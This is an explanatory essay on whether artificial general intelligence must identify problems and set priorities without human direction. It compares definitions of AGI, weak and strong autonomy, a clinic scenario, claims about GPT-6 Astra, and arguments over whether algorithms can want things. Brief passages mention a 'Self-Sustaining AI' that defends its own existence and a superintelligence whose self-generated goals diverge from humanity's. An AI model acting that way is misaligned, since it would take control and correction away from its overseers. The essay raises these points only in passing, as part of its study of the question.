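# Must artificial general intelligence find problems and set priorities without human direction?

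## What the requirement says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of work, such as playing chess. An AGI would apply knowledge from one field to another and handle problems its builders had not prepared it for. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it from about 2002. Several companies now name AGI as their goal. Researchers have never agreed on one definition, or on whether early forms of AGI already exist.

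Researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires self-direction. Some hold that a system is not an AGI unless it can identify problems and set priorities without human direction. Under this autonomy requirement, a system that only carries out requests, however well, is not yet general. Others hold that generality depends on what a system can do when someone asks, and that designers may add self-direction or leave it out. The requirement combines several abilities, and both "without human direction" and the implied "must" have more than one meaning.

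### Four parts

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the requirement in *The Tong Test*, which proposes examining candidate AGIs inside simulated three-dimensional scenes. They hold that an AGI should know what to do next "without fine-grained instructions or prompts from a human operator". Several of their cases are set in the home: a baby sits crying on the floor, a hundred-dollar bill lies near a spilled cup of coffee, and a small child asks for the sharp scissors. Nobody has told the machine what to do about the baby or the bill, and simply obeying the child would be a mistake. A system needs four abilities to handle scenes like these.

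The system must work in a real social environment. For Peng and colleagues, the state of a scene includes each agent's beliefs about it, expressed as probabilities, so it covers both where a cup is and where someone thinks it is. "Real" is a little strong, since their own test runs in a simulator and they accept virtual bodies as well as physical ones. The environment needs to include other people with their own beliefs and wishes, and circumstances need to change while the system works.

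Under this requirement, the system must notice and formulate problems that nobody has stated. Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ_initial is the set of states in which the scene may start and φ_target is the set of states that count as finished. An ordinary benchmark supplies both sets, but in problem finding the system has to supply the target itself. In one test that Peng and colleagues propose, a cup stands dangerously near the edge of a table, nobody mentions it, and the examiners watch whether the agent moves it.

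It has to rank the problems it finds. This part is easy to overlook, because a system that lists problems well seems to have done most of the work. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a score for the tasks that a system generates unprompted:

ATG = α·TR + (1 − α)·TC

TR (task relevance) measures whether the tasks answer genuine needs in the setting, and TC (task coverage) measures how many kinds of task they span. α sets the weight between the two, and the group suggests a value of 0.5. At that setting, a system with a relevance of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.5 would score 0.7. Neither term depends on order, so a kitchen robot that proposes wiping the table and then turning off a smoking stove gets the same score as one that starts with the stove. The group also measures the share of a system's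 value-relevant decisions that raters judge acceptable. That measure might reveal the mistake, but detecting problems and ranking them are still separate achievements. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists difficulty in restructuring priorities among the weaknesses of current systems.

Finally, it has to read human motives and emotions. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind", and Fu and colleagues include inferring intentions in what they call social intelligence. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* (2020) quotes the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, who regards social and emotional intelligence as the basis of how people collaborate and live in groups. *Emotional control* (2011) also holds that a highly developed AI must select its own goals, but it discusses a machine having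 emotions rather than reading them. Those emotions would help the machine choose quickly when information, time and computing power are short. Someone can accept the autonomy requirement without accepting this theory of motivation.

The last of the four parts has the weakest claim to be standard. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists an agent's faculties as autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability, but it uses "social ability" to mean communicating in a formal language, sharing out tasks among further copies of the system, and functioning among several stakeholders. A system could have all these faculties without understanding what anyone feels.

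A system can also have one of these abilities without the other. A smoke alarm only detects problems, and triage software can rank cases that nurses have typed in. Fu and colleagues address a similar difficulty with a non-compensatory rule, under which strength on one required dimension cannot make up for missing evidence on another. A high benchmark score therefore cannot replace evidence of autonomy. Their agreement with Peng and colleagues should not count as independent support, since the two groups share members.

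### How much direction

A person can direct a system closely or loosely. An assigned task is a specific job, such as clearing a table, for which the system chooses only the steps. A broad mandate is a general purpose, such as keeping a house in order, and the system decides what needs doing and what to do first. Own ends are final aims that the system sets for itself.

| Degree of direction | What people supply | What the system supplies | Kind of autonomy |
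|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The target | The steps | Weak |
| Broad mandate | The purpose | The targets, their order and the steps | Weak |
| Own ends | No final aim | The purpose and everything under it | Strong |

The words "weak" and "strong" come from a philosopher's criticism of how engineers use the word "autonomous". Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without human guidance, but assume that it has a fixed goal. A self-driving car picks its own manoeuvres, but its designers decided that it should drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Totschnig finds this notion "oddly weak" compared with the philosophical one, which goes back to Kant and means giving oneself the law, or deciding one's own goal or principle of action.

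Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes weak autonomy from strong autonomy. A weakly autonomous system chooses and carries out actions on its own judgment, but its goals are set from outside. A strongly autonomous system sets its own goals and values and acts on them. According to Yamada, weak autonomy requires perception, memory, a way of describing the system's situation, a way of acting, and a function that selects actions by weighing what the system perceives and remembers. Strong autonomy also requires a function that can rewrite that weighing, including the goals. Yamada holds that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, falls short of strong autonomy because human designers typically fix the reward in advance.

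A broad mandate therefore counts as weak autonomy, although from the outside it can look like more. A system that keeps a house in order will set itself dozens of goals in a week, but these are all instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve other goals and ultimately a purpose that somebody else chose. Much of the literature on self-directed AGI proposes no more than this. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that creates sub-goals to serve the goals humans give it. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) proposes agents that use a "predefined value system" to generate new tasks. Even Peng and colleagues, who write of a machine acting from its own "purpose", put the word in quotation marks, propose that people give the machine its values, and call for separate systems to constrain what it does.

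Other formulations could mean either. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes a definition by Roli and colleagues under which a truly general AI would identify and refine its goals "without human intervention". A system can refine goals within a mandate, though identifying them may go beyond it. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes agentic systems that "generate, prioritize, and modify their own objectives" in response to feedback and internal evaluation, and treats those objectives as intrinsic to the system. But if the designers chose the standard for that evaluation, the autonomy is still weak in Yamada's sense.

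"Without human direction" may mean without an instruction for each task or without any given purpose. The requirement could hold in only one of these senses, since an AGI might have to find its own work without needing a final aim of its own. The difference also matters greatly for safety. Wheeler's *Autonomy* begins with the fear of a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge radically from those of humankind. That fear is about a system that sets its own final aims, though a system pursuing a purpose humans gave it can go wrong in other ways.

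The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, distinguishes the fixed, measurable quantity that AI systems often have as a goal from more abstract goals. An orderly house is an abstract goal, so somebody has to decide what counts as order. The vaguer the mandate, the more of this the system decides, and with a mandate as vague as "do good", people would have decided very little. Still, whoever gave a mandate can object that the system has misread it, whereas a system with its own ends has no such mandate to misread.

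### Ability, inclination and permission

If the agent in the test leaves the cup on the edge of the table, it may not have recognised the danger, it may have recognised it but had no tendency to act unless asked, or its designers may have forbidden it to touch crockery. These are failures of ability (what a system can do), inclination (what it tends to do unasked) and permission (what it is free to do), respectively. An observer who sees only the cup cannot tell them apart. Peng and colleagues partly separate them by scoring an agent's understanding of physical and social rules apart from the values that drive its unprompted behaviour, and by placing the constraints in systems outside the agent. Their cup test measures the values, but only in an agent that can see the danger and is free to act.

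The requirement, as worded, is that the system *can* identify problems and set priorities, but much of the evidence people bring to it concerns something other than ability. For example, chatbots seldom start anything. *Against Coercion* (2026) attributes this to engineers building most publicly available language models as passive request-and-response systems. A small change in the surrounding software can remove the need for a person's request. If a timer sends a model the latest sensor readings every ten minutes, the model is still responding to an input, but it can notice things without a person asking. Whether it notices the right things is a question about ability, and an ordinary chatbot's failure to start anything doesn't answer it.

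A system's permissions can also vary while the underlying model stays the same. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy and generality as separate dimensions of an agent, and notes that one model's profile may vary hugely with the environment and tools that people give it. Its scale of autonomy has six levels. At A.0, the system acts only as its principal (the person or group in charge) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.5, it performs all tasks without oversight or control. The scale is worded in terms of what a system "can" do, but its upper levels differ largely in how much people still supervise, so a developer could move a system up or down the scale without changing its abilities.

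Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard A.5 as a desirable goal only if the system's reach is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues against full autonomy. Neither position contradicts the autonomy requirement, since one can believe both that an AGI would have to be *able* to find problems and set priorities and that nobody should let it act on them unsupervised.

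### Three readings of "must"

Some authors treat the requirement as part of the definition of AGI. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, calls "the requirement for full autonomy" the most important aspect of AGI, meaning the ability to decide and act even without outside commands. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" in a minimal list of characteristics of general intelligence. By that list, an algorithm that cannot set its own goals is not an AGI, whatever else it can do. Test results cannot refute a definition, so critics can only ask whether it is a good one, for instance whether it fits the ordinary meaning of "general" and whether it sorts systems usefully.

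A claim of practical necessity is easier to challenge. On this reading, a general system without self-direction is conceivable, but nobody will manage to build one. Peng and colleagues argue that developers can gather only so much training data and write only so many rules, and daily life keeps producing cases that neither covers. They expect an agent that explores on its own, and learns from what happens and from human feedback, to cover more of those cases. They cite experiments in which curiosity-driven systems discovered skills that could be combined to solve harder tasks. A system that became general purely by training on work people had chosen for it would be strong evidence against this argument. Even if the argument holds, it is about how a system learns, and a developer could let a system explore during training and then release a version that waits for requests.

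The remaining reading concerns usefulness. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reactive systems depend on human intervention, adapt poorly to novel situations and cannot pursue complex objectives independently. It concludes that the next generation "must become proactive", working from high-level objectives with little supervision. That may well be right about what people want from these systems, but demand for initiative is poor evidence that generality depends on it. A general system could disappoint its buyers by waiting for instructions, and a burglar alarm is useful because it acts without being asked, even though it is not general.

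### A clinic with one instruction

Suppose the manager of a small clinic installs an AI system and tells it only to keep the clinic running well. The system receives the vaccine refrigerator's temperature log and the messages staff post in a shared channel, and it can check whether the booking software is responding. One morning the refrigerator is warming, the booking software is down, and two staff members are in a dispute. The only sign of the dispute in the channel is that their messages to each other have become curt. Nobody has reported any of these problems to the system or asked it for anything.

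The manager's instruction is a broad mandate. The manager has given the system a purpose but has not said what counts as a problem, which problem comes first, or whether a quarrel between colleagues is the system's business. The manager also has not said what the system may do without asking, such as calling a repair firm, moving the day's appointments or writing to the two colleagues.

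## Which definitions of AGI include autonomy

Whether the clinic's system would count as an AGI depends on which definition the manager uses, and most definitions do not mention autonomy. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine well-known accounts of AGI or something close to it. Of the nine as quoted in the paper, only OpenAI's contains the word "autonomous".

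### Autonomy by name

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" could equally describe a system that finishes a month-long assignment without help or one that decides which assignments are worth doing. Much paid work, such as that of a head nurse or a maintenance engineer, consists of noticing what has gone wrong and deciding what to do about it, and a system that outperformed people at such jobs would have to find problems and rank them. But the definition only requires outperforming humans at "most" work, so a system might meet it while failing at those jobs. The charter clearly supports the autonomy requirement only if "highly autonomous" includes choosing the assignments.

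Morris and colleagues do not comment on those two words. They like that economic value gives researchers something to measure. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value, and that a system seems to need deployment before it can produce any. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft also considered a definition that leaves out autonomy, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

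*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book that starts with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". The definition also includes solving varied problems and learning to solve ones that were unknown to the system when it was built. A system could meet this definition without finding its own problems or setting its own priorities, because someone else can assign it a new problem, and a person can show self-control while working through another person's list. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition is further from requiring autonomy. It describes systems "usable" wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, and "usable" suggests a tool.

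Mustafa Suleyman's account, one of the nine, comes close to a broad mandate without using the word "autonomous". Suleyman, who prefers the term "artificial capable intelligence", proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. People set the target, and the system has to find an opportunity, compare it with others and carry it through. Morris and colleagues value the emphasis on complex tasks in the open world, but warn that aiming only at profit could introduce alignment risks, meaning the system might pursue the target in ways nobody wanted.

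### An open world with other agents in it

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, gives the fullest treatment of the social side. It takes its goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. It adapts eight conditions that the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray had proposed for the agent, its tasks and its surroundings. The environment must be dynamic and open, so that the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. Other agents must affect how well the agent does. The agent must also exist continually over a long period, which rules out a program that runs once and stops.

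The roadmap also lists 14 areas of human competency, including social interaction, emotion, motivation, and modelling oneself and others. Motivation covers creating subgoals, acting on feelings, deferring gratification and altruism, but not choosing a final aim. The 12 requirements for the system's internal design cover topics such as knowledge, deliberation and learning, but none concerns where goals come from. Adams and colleagues also refer to an agent's "assigned tasks".

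The roadmap discusses problem finding as part of the Wozniak Test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but may not have physical help. Adams and colleagues write that "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". The problems they mean are all obstacles to completing the task, such as a drip pot with its top missing or a door that nobody answers. The task itself is assigned, and the robot gets no extra credit for noticing unrelated problems such as a leaking pipe.

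The roadmap therefore strongly supports the parts of the autonomy requirement that concern the social setting and reading people, but gives weaker support for self-direction. Adams and colleagues suggest that builders could justifiably call a system "almost there" if it performed well in 90% of the competency areas across several scenarios. A system that had every area except motivation would cover 13 of the 14, or about 93%, which is enough to meet the 90% threshold. Adams and colleagues add that the competencies and the conditions are most likely neither necessary nor sufficient. They also mention a common argument that only a motivated, interacting system could become generally intelligent, but they leave the question open and suggest a story-comprehension exercise in which researchers could compare motivated systems with unmotivated ones.

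### Definitions built on ability

In a framework from Google DeepMind, Morris and colleagues rate a system on two dimensions. Performance is how well it does a task compared with skilled adults, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "Competent AGI" performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. An "Exceptional AGI" reaches the 99th percentile, and they place OpenAI's threshold at this level.

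They put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and a system work together:

| Level | Role of the AI | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A person does everything |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts of it |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person invokes it |
| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals |
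| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

Morris and colleagues say that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy. They expect a Competent AGI to make collaboration workable and an Exceptional one to make full autonomy workable, but they note that developers might build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously. One of their six principles for a good definition is to focus on potential rather than deployment. Otherwise, whether a system counts as AGI would depend on legal, social and safety decisions as well as on what it can do.

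Metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, reintroduces part of the autonomy requirement. Morris and colleagues call two metacognitive abilities key prerequisites for generality, namely learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. The second is a modest kind of problem finding, because the system has to recognise from its own uncertainty, without being told, that it needs help. If the clinic's system cannot tell whether the vaccines have spoiled and asks the manager before anyone uses them, it has recognised a problem that no person stated, but the problem concerns its own competence at a job it is already doing. A system could be excellent at this and never notice the quarrel between the two staff members. Morris and colleagues also want tests of theory of mind and social intelligence, partly because a system that misreads its users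 will serve them badly.

In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) reject the autonomy requirement most sharply, treating generality as the degree to which a system can do "work on command". They imagine telling a factory system to immediately stop assembling one product, then giving it the specification of another, a few new tools, and instructions on which defects to avoid. A general system would switch immediately and reuse what it had learned from the old job. It would also cope with unfamiliar conditions without retraining, respect safety constraints, and let people inspect its reasoning. They describe their attitude as "AI as tool" rather than "AI as organism".

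Even so, a system that works on command has to set some priorities. Steunebrink and colleagues understand intelligence as a continual trade-off between competing priorities, such as quality and deadlines, under limited time and resources. The system must respond to changes in its surroundings as well as in its orders, so it has to notice them, but it never sets its own purpose. The definition does not mention understanding people, and it suits Steunebrink and colleagues, who designed Holon to meet it. It is also more compatible with broad mandates than it seems. "Keep the clinic running well" is a command, and a system that could act on commands that loose would be more general, by this measure, than one that needed a full specification. But Holon takes its goals in a formal language that describes states of the world, so somebody would first have to spell out what "running well" means.

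Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten components, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of a total score. The components are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The list does not include setting goals. Planning is part of reasoning, but it means devising a sequence of actions "to achieve a specific goal", which the tester provides. Spotting anomalies in a picture or video also counts, but the tester supplies the material.

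"A Definition of AGI" includes social abilities, placing theory of mind under reasoning, recognising facial expressions under visual processing, and cognitive empathy under common sense. It defines "Self-Sustaining AI", which operates indefinitely, acquires resources and defends its own existence, as a separate type that could arrive before or after AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57% under this definition, and its worst result was a zero for storing new long-term memories. The scoring did not test for initiative, so a lack of initiative did not contribute to the shortfall.

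Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, come closer to requiring autonomy. Their framework of March 2026 sorts human cognition into ten faculties. One of these, executive functions, includes resolving conflicts between goals and "goal setting and maintenance", which they define as the ability to set and keep goals in order to organise and direct action. Attention includes the ability to notice new stimuli or changes in the environment that call for a response. Social cognition is a separate faculty, covering facial expressions and tone of voice, other people's beliefs and emotions, and skills such as cooperation and negotiation. The taxonomy covers abilities and leaves out a system's "propensities", or what it tends to do, which the previous section called inclination, although they consider these important for safety.

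The ability to set one's own goals is hard to test. Under their protocol, people and AI systems attempt the same tasks with the same instructions, which usually contain a goal. Even telling a system to set itself a goal directs its work. A test might avoid this by describing a messy situation and asking what the system would do, but good tests are scarce. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced a competition to design new evaluations, lists executive functions and social cognition among the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing.

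| Definition | Real social setting | Finding problems | Ranking them | Reading people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Only where paid work needs it | Depends on "highly autonomous" | Depends on "highly autonomous" | Only where paid work needs it |
| Adams and colleagues | Yes, open and with other agents | Obstacles within a task | Planning and subgoals | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Not required, though tests should resemble real tasks | Knowing when to ask for help | Not stated | Yes, through theory of mind |
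| Steunebrink and colleagues | Unconstrained, but no people specified | Changes that affect the work | Yes, among commanded goals | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Anomalies, when asked | Not stated | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Social situations, in tests | Noticing changes, setting goals | Resolving conflicting goals | Yes |

Most of these definitions include the ability to read people, which looked like the least standard part of the requirement. None of the six clearly demands that a system have goals of its own. That condition appears in more philosophical writing, such as *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, which requires autonomously defined goals.

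### An expert that never begins

Would a system count as an AGI if it could do any cognitive task expertly but never started one on its own? It would draft a treaty, diagnose a rare illness or plan a factory when asked, and do nothing between requests.

Steunebrink and colleagues would consider a highly capable system that acts only when asked close to ideal. Morris and colleagues would rate its abilities very highly and describe it as a consultant, at Level 2 of their autonomy scale. Under OpenAI's charter, the system is not AGI if "highly autonomous" includes starting work, but it is if the phrase means only finishing work unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues would apparently give it full marks, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, points out that the structure of their tests leaves out autonomous agency and that they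 never state whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

The description of the expert is also ambiguous. If it can do *any* cognitive task, it can answer the question "What needs attention here, and what should come first?" If asked this at the clinic and given the temperature log and the messages, it will list the warming refrigerator, the broken booking software and the quarrel in a sensible order. Such a system can identify problems and set priorities, but it isn't inclined to do so unasked. If it has no useful answer because it can work only on problems that somebody else has already formulated, then it cannot do every cognitive task. These two systems are very different, but a person who only ever gave them well-formed assignments could not tell them apart.

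The case for defining AGI by capability is strongest for a machine that answers when asked. If the definition also required starting work unasked, an engineer could stop a system from counting as AGI by deleting the timer that starts it from the surrounding software. The model's capabilities would be unchanged, and restoring the timer would make the system an AGI again. This would make the definition a poor basis for regulation, since companies could escape the rules by removing the timer. Morris and colleagues' principle about potential avoids this problem because a system's rating does not depend on how people use it.

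Defenders of the autonomy requirement can reply that choosing what to do is itself a cognitive task that people perform constantly. This reply accepts the capability principle and uses it to support the requirement. Morris and colleagues say that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Deciding what deserves attention in a clinic is such a task, and a system that could not do it would lack an ability that almost every adult has.

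Whether a system that cannot set its own goals could count as AGI depends partly on how a definition treats missing abilities. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark for an AGI to be very high but probably below 100%, and they leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory, so a system might qualify despite lacking one ability. Burnell and colleagues are stricter, and hold that a system lagging behind people in even one of the ten faculties clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence. However, goal setting is only one of several abilities within the faculty of executive functions. They mention that the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine its test results, and excellent planning and working memory could then hide an inability to set goals. The better argument for making goal setting compulsory is that so much other work involves it. A researcher who cannot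 tell which question is worth asking will struggle with the whole job, even if they are strong in other subjects.

The reply succeeds for the ability to find and rank problems, but it does much less to show that a general system must start work without a prompt. Someone might object that knowing when to look is part of the ability, since a refrigerator may fail at two in the morning and the manager may not ask about problems until eight. A timer that prompted the system overnight would solve this. Burnell and colleagues favour evaluating a whole system, including its built-in tools, so the expert and its timer together would count as a system that starts work on its own. They admit the odd result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But if the two systems differ only by a clock,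 that difference is a poor basis for deciding which one has general intelligence.

### The claims made for GPT-6 Astra

The lack of an agreed definition began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Both men lead companies that profit from the technology. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review dated 10 September from an organisation with its own AGI conference and journal, found that neither statement included a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which would have required him to show that the model was highly autonomous and outperformed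 people at most paid work.

The evidence of Astra's ability was considerable. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind that benchmark, warned that even a perfect score should not count as proof of AGI.

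AGI Society compared these results with the many tests researchers have proposed and concluded that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the review lists evidence from earlier GPT models in place of a result for Astra. It does the same for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from its design. The review also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

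Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, answered Huang by citing ten substantially different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This standard also tests breadth, and a system could meet it by doing only tasks that people assign.

The same holds for most of the results that supporters could cite for Astra. The published scores cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. A high score in any of these fields shows that a system can do the work an examiner sets. ARC-AGI-3 requires more, because the system has to infer the goal, but the designers of each environment have already chosen it. The clinic's manager could not learn from any of these scores whether Astra, given one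 general instruction and a morning's messages, would see to the refrigerator first.

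## Whether a general system needs goals of its own

Most definitions of AGI are satisfied if a system pursues goals that people gave it. A few theorists think this is not enough. Herbert Roitblat's 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* lists seven characteristics of general intelligence, one of which is the ability to define its own goals. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* adopts this requirement. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from Roitblat's list and go further. They argue that a general AI would have to know what it wants, so it must be able to want something. In their view algorithms cannot want anything, so no system that consists of algorithms can be an AGI.

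### What wanting requires

Roli and colleagues argue that choosing a goal requires a motive and a ranking of the alternatives. On their account, the motive comes from the agent's needs, and the ranking depends on those needs, the agent's abilities and the situation. A thirsty deer that smells a wolf near the water has two motives and has to rank them. The clinic's system also has to rank problems, but its motive came from the manager.

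Roli and colleagues define "wanting" by how an organism is organised, not by feeling or awareness, and they think that even bacteria choose between actions. An organism's parts include constraints, which steer a process without being used up by it. For example, an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged. An organism has "organisational closure" when its constraints produce one another, so that the whole keeps creating the conditions for its own existence.

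Jaeger's *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* uses a single cell to explain closure. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membrane maintains that composition by controlling what enters and leaves, and it is made of proteins and fats that the metabolism produced. If any of these processes stops, the others eventually fail.

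A cell maintains itself through closure, but to choose between actions it must also regulate its boundary with the outside world, so that it can respond differently to food and poison. Roli and colleagues hold that things can then be good or bad for the organism. Food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it. In AI research, by contrast, an "agent" is anything that turns inputs from sensors into actions. Roli and colleagues argue that such a system has no agency because its inputs entirely determine its outputs.

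That last point is weak because a trained neural network's output also depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and on any notes or conversation it has stored. Two networks with different histories can therefore respond differently to the same input. The better contrast is that a network does not have to do anything to keep existing.

### The argument from new uses

Roli and colleagues connect wanting to intelligence through "affordances". The psychologist James Gibson introduced this term for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. What counts as an affordance depends on what the agent is trying to do and what it is able to do. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

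1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm can work only with what its initial description of the world contains or implies.
4. Therefore no algorithmic system can find truly new affordances, and none can be an AGI.

As an example of using new affordances, they describe someone who patches a leaking ceiling by wrapping a cork in a wax-soaked rag, pushing it into the hole and holding it there with duct tape. Nobody made the cork for this purpose. To show that uses cannot be listed, they discuss an engine block, which can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. They claim only that nobody can say in advance what all the uses are, not that the uses are infinite. Nor can anyone deduce one use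 from another. Someone who knows that a block is heavy enough to hold down papers cannot infer from this that its corners will crack coconuts.

The premise about general intelligence is plausible, because people improvise constantly and a system that never could would fall short of them. But an AGI only has to match people, who overlook most uses of most objects. The premise about lists is also plausible, but it applies to people too. Nobody knows every possible use for an engine block, and people manage anyway, so a machine's lack of a complete list does not by itself distinguish it from people.

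### Whether an algorithm needs the list

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the premise on algorithms. Roli and colleagues illustrate it with a planning program, which receives a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions with known conditions and effects. The program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They compare an algorithm's world to Lego. A builder can make an enormous number of things, but only by joining bricks in the ways their shapes allow, a restriction that a person with a knife and sticky tape doesn't have.

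Roli and colleagues grant that a planner could discover how to open a coconut with an engine block if its data included three things: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that striking breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They take this to show how much a programmer must supply. But none of this information is about using engine blocks on coconuts. It is general information about hardness and breaking, which a system could learn by reading or by dropping things. A system doesn't need a list of uses if its knowledge is general enough to apply to new combinations, just as a speaker can understand a new sentence without having memorised a list of them.

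Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that deep-learning systems discover patterns nobody programmed. They reply that such a system finds correlations only among variables its designers defined, and improves only by a measure they chose. The variables restrict the system little, since they may be the pixels of a camera image or the words of a text. Roli and colleagues are right about the measure, but the fact that designers set a system's aim does not show that the system cannot find a new way to achieve it.

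Roli and colleagues also respond to the observation that programs often surprise their makers. They argue that a chess program's startling move still follows from its rules, and that people fail to foresee it only because they cannot calculate that far ahead. This shows that surprise alone does not prove novelty. But a human invention might also follow from processes in the brain that nobody can calculate. Roli and colleagues reject this comparison because they believe that some of what organisms do is beyond any algorithm. But that is a conclusion of their argument, so they cannot use it to support a premise.

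Roli and colleagues raise a harder problem with the example of a robot that must open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot may discover that the block is hard and sharp, or that the block slides to the left, but it cannot tell which discovery will help. If opening the coconut takes several discoveries, and none of them brings visible progress by itself, the robot can succeed only by luck. Engineers face this difficulty whenever rewards are rare. One remedy is to reward a system for learning about its surroundings in general, so that it collects useful facts before it needs them. Roli and colleagues object that people still choose this reward, which is again an objection about where the aim comes from.

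In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) offer evidence on whether an algorithm can find uses its designers did not foresee. They placed thirteen AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each without giving them a task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and could move, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. Six of them discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump gains the jump's velocity and flies much higher. The designers had not known their simulator allowed this. One of these agents then predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, and confirmed it.

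The new technique was also useful. When the researchers erased every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's written notes, its median time to land a block on the island's highest point without climbing any platform rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

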